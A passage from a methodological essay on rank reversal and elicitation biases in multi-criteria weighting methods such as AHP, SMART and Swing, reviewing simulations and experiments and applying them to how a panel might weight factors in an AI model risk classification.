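| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
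| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| D (copy of B) | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |
| Total without D | 11 | 11 | 18 | | |
| Total with D | 20 | 12 | 27 | | |

Adding D to the list moves A from narrowly below B to clearly above it, even though nobody has changed a judgment about A, B or C.

The ranks reverse because each score is divided by the total for its criterion. Without D, B's 8-point lead on criterion 1 and A's 8-point lead on criterion 2 are both worth 8/11, so they cancel out and B's one-point lead on criterion 3 puts it ahead. D adds 9 points to the total for criterion 1 but only 1 point to that for criterion 2. B's lead on criterion 1 is then worth 8/20, or 0.40, while A's lead on criterion 2 is worth 8/12, or 0.67. The final order is the same as if the panel had kept the old scores and changed the criteria weights from a third each to 0.26, 0.43 and 0.31.

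### How often a change to the list reorders it

In *Rank Reversal in AHP with consistent judgements*, Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella used simulation to estimate how often rank reversal occurs. In each of 100,000 trials, they drew random scores from 1 to 9 for four items under five criteria, removed one item and checked whether the other three kept their order. Reversals were more frequent when the criteria had more equal weights, and occurred in about 23% of cases when the weights were nearly equal. All the simulated judgments were consistent, so greater consistency would not have prevented the reversals.

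Combining the comparisons of five simulated decision makers lowered the rate of rank reversal. Fedrizzi and colleagues suggest that consensus may reduce reversals, but the simulated comparisons were random, so the averaging itself may explain the drop.

Liu and Zhang (2020), in *A modified axiomatic foundation of the analytic hierarchy process*, show that adding or removing an item cannot reorder the others if there is only one criterion and the comparisons are consistent, or if every criterion ranks the items in the same order. Rank reversal therefore cannot occur when a panel consistently answers the single question "Which of these risks is worse, and by how much?" It can occur when different items rank higher on different criteria.

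Methods other than AHP have related problems. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, reran 27 published combinations of a ranking method and a data set. They made the items below the top one slightly worse by random amounts, one at a time, and the top item stayed the same in 26 of the 27 cases. This was a mild test, because the changes were no larger than the gap to the next item down. They also split each problem into pairs of items and ranked each pair separately. In four cases the results ran in a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. In 13 cases (48%), the ranking they rebuilt from the pairs differed from the original. The top of a ranking still seems much more stable than the middle, but that offers little reassurance about a classification with a cut-off in the middle.

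### Are some reversals legitimate?

Thomas Saaty and Luis Vargas replied to Belton and Gear in 1984 that a reversal need not be a mistake. Saaty and colleagues later gave the example of a woman who slightly prefers the first of two hats. When the shop assistant finds another copy of the first hat, the woman buys the second, because she doesn't want to meet someone in the same hat. They thought it would be odd to insist that an option's value and rank could not fall even if copies of it filled the universe.

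Critics appeal to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a choice between two things should not depend on a third that nobody will choose. They can accept the hat story because the copy was relevant, since the buyer learned from it that other people might wear the same hat. If uniqueness matters, the analyst can make it a criterion. Saaty and colleagues object that such a criterion makes each option's score depend on all the other options, which contradicts the independence the critics want. That is true, but an explicit criterion makes the dependence visible, and people who don't care about uniqueness can leave it out.

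The distributive mode gives them no such choice, because it discounts B after D is added whether or not anyone values uniqueness. The discount affects every option that does well on criterion 1, including options nobody has copied. Saaty and colleagues report that the distributive mode usually gives the same ranking as methods that ignore uniqueness, except when the list contains copies or near copies. But Fedrizzi and colleagues simulated random items, not copies, so scarcity can hardly justify most of the reversals they found.

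Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, rejects Belton and Gear's example for another reason, which is that it treats estimated scores as exact. In Kazibudzki's example, four items have true weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. An expert who knows these weights but has to round every ratio to Saaty's scale produces a perfectly consistent table in which the best item ties with the next two at 0.29. B's original lead of 0.02 over A in Belton and Gear's example is well within that sort of error, so Kazibudzki is right that nobody should read much into it. But error in the judgments can't explain the reversal, because adding D takes B's score from 104% of A's to 79% while the judgments about A and B stay the same.

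Cabral and colleagues attribute a more philosophical defence to José Figueira and Bernard Roy, who argue that decision methods don't uncover a ranking that already exists, so an unstable ranking doesn't prove a method wrong. This may satisfy a committee that uses the method to explore its own preferences, but it is a poor answer to a company whose AI model moves to a stricter level because a competitor has released another model.

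Scarcity is also the wrong idea for risk. A dangerous model is no less dangerous when a second copy exists, whereas a hat may become less desirable. If anything, the second copy gives attackers another chance to get hold of the model.

### Ideal mode, absolute measurement and multiplication

Belton and Gear proposed dividing the scores under each criterion by the highest score instead of the total. Saaty later adopted a version of this, called the ideal mode, and Saaty and colleagues say that all known AHP software implements it. In the example, A then scores 0.67 and B scores 0.70. Adding D, a copy of B, doesn't change these scores because D can't exceed the highest score on any criterion.

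Adding an option that sets a new maximum can still reorder the others. Suppose the panel adds E instead of D, and E scores 18 on criterion 1, twice B's score, and 1 on the other two. E is then 18 times as good as A on criterion 1, a ratio beyond Saaty's scale, which stops at 9, but one that measured data could easily give. Dividing by the new maximum halves B's score on criterion 1. A now leads B by 0.65 to 0.54, and E comes third with 0.41. Kazibudzki notes that Saaty and Vargas answered Belton and Gear's proposal with a counterexample in 1984, and that Jonathan Barzilai and Boaz Golany later showed that no way of normalising the scores prevents every reversal.

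Saaty and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the benchmark. The best items on the original list define a score of 1, and the panel compares new items only with that benchmark, so they can score above 1. E then scores 2 on criterion 1, and B stays ahead of A. This amounts to absolute measurement, in which assessors rate each item separately against an outside standard, such as kilograms or a written description of each level. No item's score depends on any other item, so adding or removing items cannot reorder the rest.

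Barzilai and Golany's own solution was to use a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its criterion's weight and multiplies the results. Adding an item changes the total that a criterion's scores are divided by, but this divides every item's final score by the same number, so the order stays the same. When Fedrizzi and colleagues moved in small steps from multiplying scores to averaging them, the rate of reversal rose steadily from zero.

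| Rule | A, B and C only | With D | With E instead of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores add up to 1 | B, A, C | A, then B and D tied, C | A, B, E, C |
| Ideal mode, new maximum each time | B, A, C | B and D tied, A, C | A, B, E, C |
| Fixed benchmark or outside scale | B, A, C | B and D tied, A, C | E, B, A, C |
| Weighted geometric mean | B, A, C | B and D tied, A, C | B, A, E, C |

Only the last two rules keep B ahead of A in both tests, but they rank E differently. The fixed benchmark puts E first because E's extraordinary score on one criterion makes up for its low scores elsewhere. Multiplication puts E third because it favors balanced scores. Since both rules are stable in these tests, the choice between them depends on how the factors combine in reality.

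Saaty and colleagues have two objections to multiplication. The first is that a small score with a small exponent can exceed a larger score with a larger exponent, so the smaller score seems to count for more. This isn't very convincing, because all items have the same exponent on any one criterion, and the better item always gets the bigger number. The second objection is stronger. If the criteria are parts of a known total, such as several costs in the same currency, adding them gives the right answer and multiplying them doesn't. An AI classification that estimates total expected harm from separate sources should therefore add the expected harms from each source. But it should multiply the likelihood of each harm by its severity, because a harm that cannot happen adds nothing to expected harm, however severe it would be.

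### Adding, dropping or splitting a factor

Even when items are rated on a fixed scale, changing the list of factors can change their ranking. Some of these changes should affect the ranking because they add new information about the models. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Model A leads Model B by 0.62 to 0.52. If the panel adds a fourth factor, such as the ability to copy itself, with a weight of 0.1, the old weights shrink by a tenth and Model A's lead falls to 0.09. Model B then overtakes Model A only if it rates more than 0.9 higher on the new factor. If the new factor has a weight of 0.2, a difference of more than 0.4 is enough.

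A reversal is harder to defend when it follows from dropping a factor on which the models are equal. Models A and B both rate 0.5 on reach, so reach doesn't distinguish them. Suppose a hierarchy weights help to attackers at 0.45 and a branch called "exposure" at 0.55, split into 0.30 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. Model A leads by 0.605 to 0.530. If the panel drops reach, autonomy becomes the only factor in its branch and its weight rises to 0.55. Model B then leads by 0.63 to 0.58.

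The new weights caused the reversal. If the panel had rescaled the remaining weights in proportion, to 0.60 and 0.40, Model A would still have led, by 0.64 to 0.54. Saaty and colleagues reply similarly to critics who used such cases against AHP, arguing that changing the weights caused the reversal and that a panel should keep a factor even if all the items tie on it. Proportional rescaling preserves only the order, though. Under the original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a model with a rating of 0.5 for reach and a total of 0.59 falls below the cut-off of 0.60. Dropping reach and rescaling the other weights in proportion raises its total to 0.61, which moves it to the upper level.

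Contradictory answers make matters worse, because the comparisons with one factor then affect the weights of the others. Recall the expert who says that help is 3 times as important as autonomy, autonomy 3 times as important as reach, and help 4 times as important as reach. The table passes the consistency test and makes help 2.3 times as heavy as autonomy. Without reach, only the direct answer remains, and help becomes 3 times as heavy. Consider two new models:

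| | Help | Autonomy | Reach | Score with reach | Score without reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.569 | 0.600 |
| Model Q | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.581 | 0.575 |

When a panel drops a factor on which Models P and Q tie and recalculates the weights from the shortened table, Model P moves ahead of Model Q and into the upper level. Rescaling the old weights proportionally would have kept Model Q ahead.

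Splitting a factor has a similar effect. With equal weights for all three factors, Models A and B tie at 0.57. If someone splits autonomy into two items, such as task length and need for supervision, and gives each model its old autonomy rating on both, equal weights for the four items put Model B ahead by 0.65 to 0.53. Splitting help to attackers instead puts Model A ahead by 0.63 to 0.50. Whoever writes the list of factors can therefore change which model scores higher without changing any ratings. This is easy to correct mathematically by dividing the original factor's weight among its parts. Whether people do this when they state their own weights is an empirical question.

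### Weights that contradict the experts

Even when the list of items stays the same, contradictory answers can produce weights that reverse an expert's direct preference, as in Ishizaka and Siraj's table. Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, counted these reversals in 50,000 random tables. Random weights would reverse half of the comparisons. Eigenvector weights reversed 22% in tables of three items, 37% in tables of six and 42% in tables of ten. Geometric mean weights also reversed 22% in tables of three, but 33% in tables of six and 37% in tables of ten.

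Real experts don't fill in tables at random, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Mazurek and Kułakowski simulated milder contradictions and found a much lower rate, about 10%.

Furtado and Johnson also show when a panel can avoid these reversals. If an expert's preferences form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, any set of weights must contradict at least one of them. If there is no circle, some set of weights always respects every preference and is also efficient, meaning that no other weights fit all the comparisons at least as well and some of them better. But an efficient set of weights can still reverse a preference. In one of their tables, the expert considers item 2 twice as important as item 3, yet an efficient set of weights gives item 3 twice the weight of item 2. Checking the answers for circles is therefore a useful addition to the consistency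 ratio, and a panel can easily explain a circle to the expert who produced it.

### Reversal from stronger or weaker preferences

Weights can also change order when the same rule strengthens or weakens every preference. This matters when experts say only which of two things is more important and the analyst chooses the numbers. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, found an example in a NASA manual on equipment for a planned space station near the Moon. Astronauts compared 20 capabilities in pairs, marking the more important one or a tie. The manual coded "more important" as 2 and a tie as 1, and applied AHP.

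Mazurek and Calvo took the first six capabilities and replaced the code 2 with other numbers. With a code of 2, rubbish removal ranks above a table for the crew, with weights of 0.163 and 0.162. With a code of 6, the table ranks higher, with weights of 0.147 for the table and 0.137 for rubbish removal. The astronauts' answers are the same in both cases, and the original table of comparisons passes the consistency test with a ratio of 0.08. The geometric mean gives the two capabilities equal weights whatever the code, so the eigenvector method ranked two items that the astronauts' answers did not separate. Since the test used only six of the 20 capabilities, it doesn't show that NASA's full ranking would have changed.

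Calvo and Mazurek (2026), in *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices*, credit a 1993 paper by Christian Genest and colleagues with first demonstrating this effect, and they measure how common it is. For each table size from three to nine items, they generated 5,000 random sets of answers, in which a tie and a preference in either direction were equally likely. They coded the preferences as 2, calculated eigenvector weights, then recalculated them with each code from 3 to 9. They counted a reversal if any of these codes changed the order of any two items, including by making or breaking a tie.

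| Items | Any change in order | New top item | Any change, in tables with a consistency ratio below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 6.8% | 26.5% |
| 6 | 60.9% | 10.6% | 52.3% |
| 7 | 79.6% | 12.1% | 77.6% |
| 9 | 94.5% | 15.5% | 94.2% |

A larger table has more pairs that can swap, so some of the increase is expected. The "consistent" tables in the last column still contain random answers, so they are weak evidence that consistency offers almost no protection. With a code of 2, no single contradiction can be very large, and 72.5% of the random nine-item tables passed the test. A careful panel would probably see fewer reversals than the table suggests. The high pass rate still counts against the consistency ratio as a way to screen out random answers.

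In another simulation, Calvo and Mazurek gave each preference its own strength between 1.2 and 9 and then squared all the answers, a drastic change that turns a 9 into an 81. The rates were similar, from 14.1% for four items to 94.8% for nine. A common shortcut for AHP weights, which scales each column to add up to 1 and then averages each row, did no better than the eigenvector in either simulation.

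Squaring every answer, or raising it to any other positive power, does the same to each row's geometric mean, so the geometric mean method keeps the factors in order. But the weights still move closer together or further apart, which can change the order of the AI models being classified. Suppose an expert ranks help above autonomy and autonomy above reach, without saying by how much. If the analyst codes each preference as 2, help weighs 1.6 times as much as autonomy, and Model Q leads Model P by 0.59 to 0.54. If the analyst codes each preference as 6, help weighs 3.3 times as much, and Model P leads by 0.60 to 0.57, even though the factors are still in the same order. (The table with sixes fails the consistency test, so the panel would at least get a warning.) The only real remedy is to ask experts how much more important one factor is than another, over stated ranges, instead of letting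 the analyst choose the number.

### Which reversals can affect an AI classification

The danger of rank reversal depends on what the experts compare. If they compare AI risks with one another under several factors, and the scores under each factor add up to 1, Belton and Gear's example applies directly. Let A be an engineered pathogen and B a cyberattack, and let the three criteria be likelihood, deaths and difficulty of recovery. The cyberattack ranks first. If someone then splits it into attacks on hospitals and attacks on power grids, each with the same scores as the original entry, the pathogen moves to the top, even though there is no new information about pathogens. Lists of AI risks often contain overlapping entries, so near copies are a practical problem. The same danger arises when experts compare AI models with one another, and new models are released every few weeks.

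A scheme avoids rank reversal if it uses pairwise comparison only to set factor weights and rates each model on a fixed scale. A model's score then depends only on its own ratings and the weights, so adding a model can't change the scores or order of the others. Rating models relative to one another brings the problem back. For example, measuring capability as a share of the current best model's result is the ideal mode with a maximum that changes whenever a better model arrives, and ranking models by percentile makes each rating depend on the rest of the list.

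A new model may exceed the top of a fixed scale. Assessors could raise the top, but they would then have to change the weights, as the autonomy example showed, and recalculate the cut-off. They could instead cap the rating at 1, but then a model that works alone for ten days and one that works alone for forty would get the same autonomy rating. They could also let ratings exceed 1, as Saaty and colleagues do with new alternatives. This keeps every old score and places the new model above the old range, but it assumes that the thirtieth day of autonomy adds as much risk as the third.

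Adding, dropping or splitting a factor can change the order of models even on a fixed scale. Before adopting a new list of factors, developers of a classification can score the existing models under both lists and publish which ones change level. They can defend a change that occurs because a new factor captures a real danger, but they should correct the weights if a model moves only because the new list splits one factor in two.

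## Experiments on how the question changes the weights

The effect of an analyst's arithmetic can be worked out mathematically, but finding out how people respond to the question takes experiments. In the most useful design, the same people weight the same factors several times and only the question changes. If their opinions stay the same, their weights should too.

### Starting low and starting high

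In two older weighting methods, people assign points instead of making comparisons. In SMART (the simple multi-attribute rating technique), they give 10 points to the least important factor and higher scores to the others. In Swing, they imagine an option with the worst level of every factor, choose the factor they would most like to raise to its best level, and give that improvement 100 points. They give the other improvements 100 points or fewer. In both methods, each factor's weight is its points divided by the total, so in principle it makes no difference whether people start from 10 or 100.

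Anchoring may affect the weights experts give. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 said 25% on average, while those who saw it stop at 65 said 45%.

Suppose someone considers help to attackers five times as important as reach. With SMART, reach gets 10 points and help should get 50. If the person moves only 80% of the way from 10 to 50, help gets 42 points and counts 4.2 times as much as reach. With Swing, help gets 100 points and reach should get 20. If the person moves only 80% of the way from 100 to 20, reach gets 36 points and help counts only 2.8 times as much. Both methods understate the difference, but Swing understates it more.

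*Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) tested this on 146 university students in Tehran. The students weighted cost, time, environmental impact and comfort for a choice between bus, rapid bus, taxi and metro. They used three methods in random order: SMART, Swing and the best-worst method, which compares each factor with both the most and the least important one. The table gives the average weights for the 84 students whose most and least important factors were the same under all three methods.

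| Factor | Swing | SMART | Best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.367 | 0.425 | 0.555 |
| Second | 0.292 | 0.304 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.222 | 0.207 | 0.144 |
| Least important | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

On these averages, the top factor gets about 3 times as much weight as the bottom one with Swing, 6.5 times with SMART and 9 times with the best-worst method. SMART and the best-worst method don't differ significantly in the weight they give the bottom factor. The best-worst method's extra weight on the top factor comes almost entirely from the two middle factors.

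Rezaei and colleagues left out the other 62 students because their most or least important factor changed across the three methods. That made the comparison cleaner, but it removed the people whose answers depended most on the method, so the averages probably understate the disagreement.

A method that corrects for anchoring should produce a wider spread of weights, and Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the best-worst weights are less biased. But they acknowledge that they had no true weights to compare with. If the top factor's true weight was 0.43, SMART was nearly right and the best-worst method was furthest off. The theory is also weaker than it looks, because a proof in the same paper assumes that SMART understates the less important factors the most, which would exaggerate the differences between factors instead of shrinking them. Jafar Rezaei, the lead author, invented the best-worst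 method.

An earlier experiment did have true values to check the answers against. Rezaei (2021), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, asked people to estimate known quantities from a graphic. Their estimates for the largest item were 0.024 higher with SMART than with Swing, and their estimates for the smallest were 0.022 lower. With both methods, people underestimated the large items and overestimated the small ones, as the theory predicts. This is better evidence that SMART and Swing compress differences, but judging quantities in a picture differs from judging importance, and the study left the best-worst method for later work.

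One person's weights can differ between methods by much more than the average gaps of a few hundredths. Rezaei and colleagues mention a participant in another experiment who scored three factors 100, 90 and 70 with Swing, and 40, 20 and 10 with SMART. If those factors were help, autonomy and reach, their weights would be 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27 with Swing, and 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 with SMART. Model A would score 0.58 with the Swing weights and 0.64 with the SMART weights. The cut-off is 0.60, so the choice of method would decide the model's level.

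AI experts might resist anchoring better than students choosing a bus. Rezaei and colleagues cite several studies in which expertise reduced anchoring, but warn that findings on remedies are inconsistent. In one sentencing experiment, even a number from a dice roll influenced legal professionals.

### Trade-offs with a different yardstick

In the trade-off procedure, researchers ask people how large a change in one factor would be as good as a given change in another, and calculate the weights from the answers. The questions never use the word "importance". They are close to the kind of question an AI risk classification needs, because they state the ranges. The procedure still requires a yardstick, a factor that people adjust or compare with in every question.

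In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) tested whether the yardstick affects the weights. They analysed answers from 336 people in six European countries who were choosing an imaginary flat. Rent ranged from 600 to 1,500 euros a month, the commute from 5 to 15 kilometres, and the distance to the shops from 100 to 500 metres. Rent mattered most to 85% of participants.

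When rent is the yardstick, a typical question is what rent cut would be as good as shortening the commute from 15 kilometres to 5. If the answer is 450 euros and every euro counts the same, the commute has half the weight of rent. But someone who starts from the highest rent and stops too soon, at a cut of 360 euros, gives the commute only 40% of the weight of rent. When the yardstick is the least important factor, distance to the shops, people instead adjust the commute to match the full improvement in that distance. Stopping too soon then makes the commute look more valuable.

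The results fit this explanation. The middle factor's average weight was 0.272 with the most important factor as the yardstick and 0.331 with the least important. The average weight of the most important factor fell from 0.592 to 0.553, and that of the least important fell from 0.135 to 0.116. For one participant, the middle factor's weight differed by 0.66 between the two calculations.

Sun and colleagues recommend combining both sets of answers, a method introduced by Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2022) in *Best worst tradeoff method*. Rezaei co-wrote both papers. The combined method gave average weights of 0.581, 0.299 and 0.116, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that it reduces the bias. But the combined weights use the same answers as the other two sets of weights, so they would be expected to fall between them. With three factors, the least important one must mathematically have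 the same weight as it has when it is the yardstick. Combining the answers is a sensible precaution if the two errors are in opposite directions, but this experiment can't show that the combined weights are closer to what people really want.

Anchoring can affect the ratings as well as the weights. To rate autonomy from 0 to 1, for example, assessors need to know how many days count as halfway between harmless and worst. Analysts often ask experts for this midpoint and suggest a level to start from. *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, 2026) includes an experiment on this procedure, again about choosing a flat. The starting level shifted people's midpoints and could change which option came out best. Leaving out the starting level reduced the bias, and so did adding a second one from the opposite end of the scale. Both remedies take little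 effort. On a scale of forty days, an analyst could ask half the experts to work up from two days and the other half to work down from thirty-eight.

### Five methods, one person

Anchoring is only one reason methods disagree. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) ran an online experiment with 407 people, mostly students in the United States and Finland. Each participant named three jobs or careers they might realistically choose and picked two to five criteria, such as salary. They then weighted the criteria with five methods in random order: SMART, Swing, trade-offs, AHP and direct weighting, in which people give each criterion any number they like.

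Some participants used AHP with Saaty's 1-to-9 scale, and others used a "balanced" scale that has the same verbal labels but assigns smaller numbers to most of them. "Strongly more important" counts as 5 on Saaty's scale and 2.33 on the balanced one. The table shows two ratios. One is the top criterion's weight divided by the second criterion's, given as a range of averages across groups of participants. The other is the highest weight divided by the lowest, for people with five criteria.

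| Method | First over second | Highest over lowest, five criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Swing | 1.23–1.45 | 3.5 |
| Direct weighting | 1.31–1.62 | 3.9 |
| Trade-offs | 1.36–1.56 | 4.8 |
| SMART | 1.46–1.83 | 6.2 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.17–2.44 | 5.6–6.5 |
| AHP, Saaty's scale | 3.76–3.93 | 7.1–7.4 |

The same people typically rated the top criterion nearly four times as important as the second when they used AHP with Saaty's scale, but less than twice as important when they used any of the other four methods.

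Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen think people choose their answers from a small set of convenient numbers. With Swing, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, and with SMART 44% did. Hardly anyone went above 100 with SMART or below 10 with Swing, although the rules allowed both. Someone who scores two criteria 100 and 80 may give a third 50 mainly to show that it ranks third, in which case the distances between the scores are partly habit.

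The AHP answers support this explanation. If people were thinking in ratios, they should have chosen stronger words when the numbers behind the words were smaller, but they did so only slightly. "Strongly more important" made up 22% of the answers with Saaty's scale and 18% with the balanced one, while "very strongly" rose from 13% to 19%. As a result, 86% of the answers on Saaty's scale put one criterion at least three times above another, compared with 45% on the balanced scale. Much of the difference in weights therefore came from how the scale's designer assigned numbers to the words. Hämäläinen had helped to devise the balanced scale, but any resulting bias would not easily explain the two groups' choice of words.

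The disagreement mattered less for the final choice of job. All five methods gave the same order of the three jobs for 56% of participants and the same top job for 69%. For the remaining 31%, the top job depended on the method, even with only three options. A classification with a cut-off is more sensitive to such disagreement, because a model can change level without changing its rank.

Asking people which result they prefer doesn't settle which method is best. On a scale from 1 (the best) to 5, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants rated the results of all the methods between 2.4 and 2.8. Other tests of satisfaction are no more informative. *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, by Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people looking for a room to rent were happier with AHP's choice than with a random one, which is a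 weak test. In another experiment, 80% of the participants changed their initial ranking after working through a formal method, mostly towards the method's ranking. They may have done so because the method clarified their thinking or because they deferred to it.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen advise using more than one method. If a panel on AI risk used two, the gap between the two weights for each factor would give a rough idea of how much the weight depends on how the question is asked, and members could discuss the factors with the largest gaps.

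### Bunched weights

People often give different factors nearly the same weight, a tendency called equalising bias. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) compared five methods by having 146 university students weight the factors in a choice of public transport. The weights were closer to equal with SMART, Swing and point allocation, in which people divide a fixed number of points among the factors, than with AHP and the best-worst method. The anchoring experiment in Tehran had the same number of students and the same task, so the two studies may not be independent.

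Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's results suggest that the scale used in AHP and the best-worst method, rather than lower bias, may explain the spread in their weights. Both methods use Saaty's scale, where even "moderate" importance means 3 to 1. If people choose the words and pay little attention to the numbers, the scale will spread their weights even when their opinions are not that strong. Someone who thinks that help to attackers matters a little more than autonomy, say by 1.3 to 1, cannot express that because the scale has no value between 1 and 2.

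In the few tests with known answers, the wider spread of weights wasn't more accurate either. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite a 1989 experiment by Bertram Schoner and William Wedley in which AHP was less accurate than a procedure similar to SMART. They also cite a later experiment in which the balanced scale narrowed the spread of the weights and made them more accurate. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that SMART's weights are too close together and AHP's are closer to the truth. Which method is more accurate may depend on the real ratios, since Saaty's scale exaggerates small differences and cuts off very large ones.

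The 2021 study by Rezaei and colleagues also found that grouping factors under headings, and weighting the headings first and then the factors within each, reduced bunching with all five methods. Some of this reduction would occur even if people thought no more carefully, because the two sets of weights are multiplied. Suppose a panel splits the weight 60 to 40 between two headings and again 60 to 40 between the two factors under each. The four factors get 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, so the heaviest counts 2.25 times as much as the lightest, although the panel never stated a ratio above 1.5. The panel might not accept 2.25 if asked about it directly.

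None of this proves that the best-worst method spreads weights too far. It may suit problems in which one factor really dominates. But the experiments that favour it mostly measure how spread out the weights are, and Rezaei's own 2026 review of the method still lists "behavioral validation" as a task for future research.

### Split factors and longer scales

When a panel splits a factor into parts, such as autonomy into task length and need for supervision, its members tend to give the parts more total weight than they gave the whole. Researchers call this splitting bias. Rezaei and colleagues list seven studies of it published between 1988 and 2008.

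Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's results show how splitting a criterion could increase its total weight. In their experiment, the ratio between the top two criteria stayed about the same however many criteria a person had, so new criteria didn't change how people compared the old ones. Suppose an expert gives help to attackers 100 points and autonomy 80, which makes autonomy 44% of the total. Autonomy is then split into task length and supervision, and the expert scores help 100, task length 80 and supervision 50, using the same sort of round numbers as before. Autonomy now has 130 points out of 230, or 57%. An analyst could avoid this by asking for autonomy's total weight before dividing it, but that brings back the multiplication problem. It seems safer to ask both ways and show the expert the difference.

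Changing the range of a scale causes a similar difficulty. If the autonomy scale grows from ten days to forty and an expert keeps its weight at 0.5, each day counts only a quarter as much, and the expert probably won't notice.

Experiments suggest that many people would do that. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen describe a 1993 study by Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber in which people who used SMART were particularly insensitive to changes in the ranges. In 1995, Gregory Fischer found the same problem with direct weighting, but found that Swing and trade-off weights reflected the ranges better. This makes sense because Swing asks people to value an improvement from the worst level to the best, and trade-off questions state the amounts.

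Just printing the ranges next to the question may not help. Some of Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants saw the ranges when they made their AHP comparisons and others didn't. With Saaty's scale, the average ratio between the top two criteria was 3.93 with the ranges and 3.76 without them, which was not a significant difference. The second group may have remembered the ranges, since everybody had worked with them in other parts of the experiment, or both groups may have ignored them. A panel on AI risk could test its own members by asking some about a ten-day scale and others about a forty-day one, and checking whether their weights differ enough to reflect the difference in scale.

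### Testing repaired comparisons on people

The case for repairing contradictory comparisons rests on the assumption that the repaired table is closer to what the expert thinks. Linares (2009) tested this in *Are inconsistent decisions better?* with 18 graduate students, who compared five compact cars in pairs. After a program removed the contradictions and produced a new ranking, most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences any better. "Most" could mean as few as ten students, and the students had no say in which answers the program changed.

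In a later experiment, reported in Ishizaka and Antoniades's *Are inconsistent decision better?*, 62 people compared five ways of getting to Gatwick airport for a weekend trip and the distances of five cities from Portsmouth, in either order. Anyone whose consistency ratio was above 0.1 got two repaired versions of their table of comparisons. A program produced one automatically. For the other, the software showed the participant the most inconsistent comparison and let them revise it, then moved on to the next until the table met the threshold or the participant had considered every entry.

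The participants then chose between the three results without knowing how each was produced. For the trip to Gatwick, 13 preferred the version they had revised, 14 the automatic repair and 12 their original answers, as would be expected if they had chosen at random. The experiment did not reproduce Linares's finding that automatic repair made the results worse.

The distances had known answers. In the table, a higher weight means that a city is closer to Portsmouth.

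| City | True weight | Original | Revised by participant | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southampton | 0.471 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.338 |
| London | 0.267 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.267 |
| Cardiff | 0.162 | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.226 |
| Liverpool | 0.078 | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.101 |
| Edinburgh | 0.022 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.068 |

The errors in the average weights add up to 0.11 for the original answers, 0.12 for the answers people revised themselves and 0.27 for the answers a program repaired automatically. The program made the tables consistent partly by shrinking the differences between cities, which moved the weights away from the truth. Letting people revise their own answers made almost no difference on average. The original weights already understated the largest differences. By the true weights, Southampton is about 21 times as close as Edinburgh, but the highest answer the scale allows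 is 9.

Ishizaka and Antoniades conclude that the effort of interactive repair is "questionable". They also report that the original answers were closest to the true distances more often than either repaired version. *Experimental evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive inconsistency correction* (Antoniades and Ishizaka, 2014), an earlier paper on 31 participants, reports that the original answers were closest for 20 people, the revised ones for 9 and the automatic repair for 2. This count is weaker evidence than it appears, because 13 of the 31 had not revised anything, so their original and "revised" weights were identical. If the count credited those ties to the original answers, the original answers were closest for only 7 of the 18 people who did revise.

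Participants' preferences were a poor guide to accuracy. Of the 34 who had a repaired version of the distances, 18 preferred their own revision, 12 their original answers and 4 the automatic repair. They could tell that the automatic repair was bad. The 18 to 12 preference for their revisions over their original answers was not statistically significant, and the revisions did not make the weights more accurate on average.

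These experiments tested repairs made after people had answered. The live prompts that Ishizaka and Siraj propose could catch typing errors and misread questions earlier, but researchers would still have to test them on people, preferably using questions with known answers.

The form of the question may also affect how many contradictions need repairing. Cavallo and colleagues had 120 architecture students in Naples compare universities in one of four ways, with 30 students assigned to each. The students who stated differences ("how much more?") contradicted themselves more than those who stated ratios ("how many times more?") or degrees of preference between 0 and 1.

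The distance experiment is a strong argument against letting a program change an AI risk panel's comparisons without asking the experts. If the experts revise their own answers, the analyst can keep the original tables and score the models with both the original and revised weights. A model whose level changes between the two deserves a closer look, whichever table has the better consistency ratio.

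## Experiments on asking experts to score again

In the experiment on distances from Portsmouth, people who revised their contradictory comparisons got no closer to the truth on average, but they had learned nothing new between their two answers. Panels more often ask for a second score after showing experts what their colleagues think. The new score may be more accurate or only closer to everyone else's, and researchers can tell which by using questions with known answers.

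### The Delphi method

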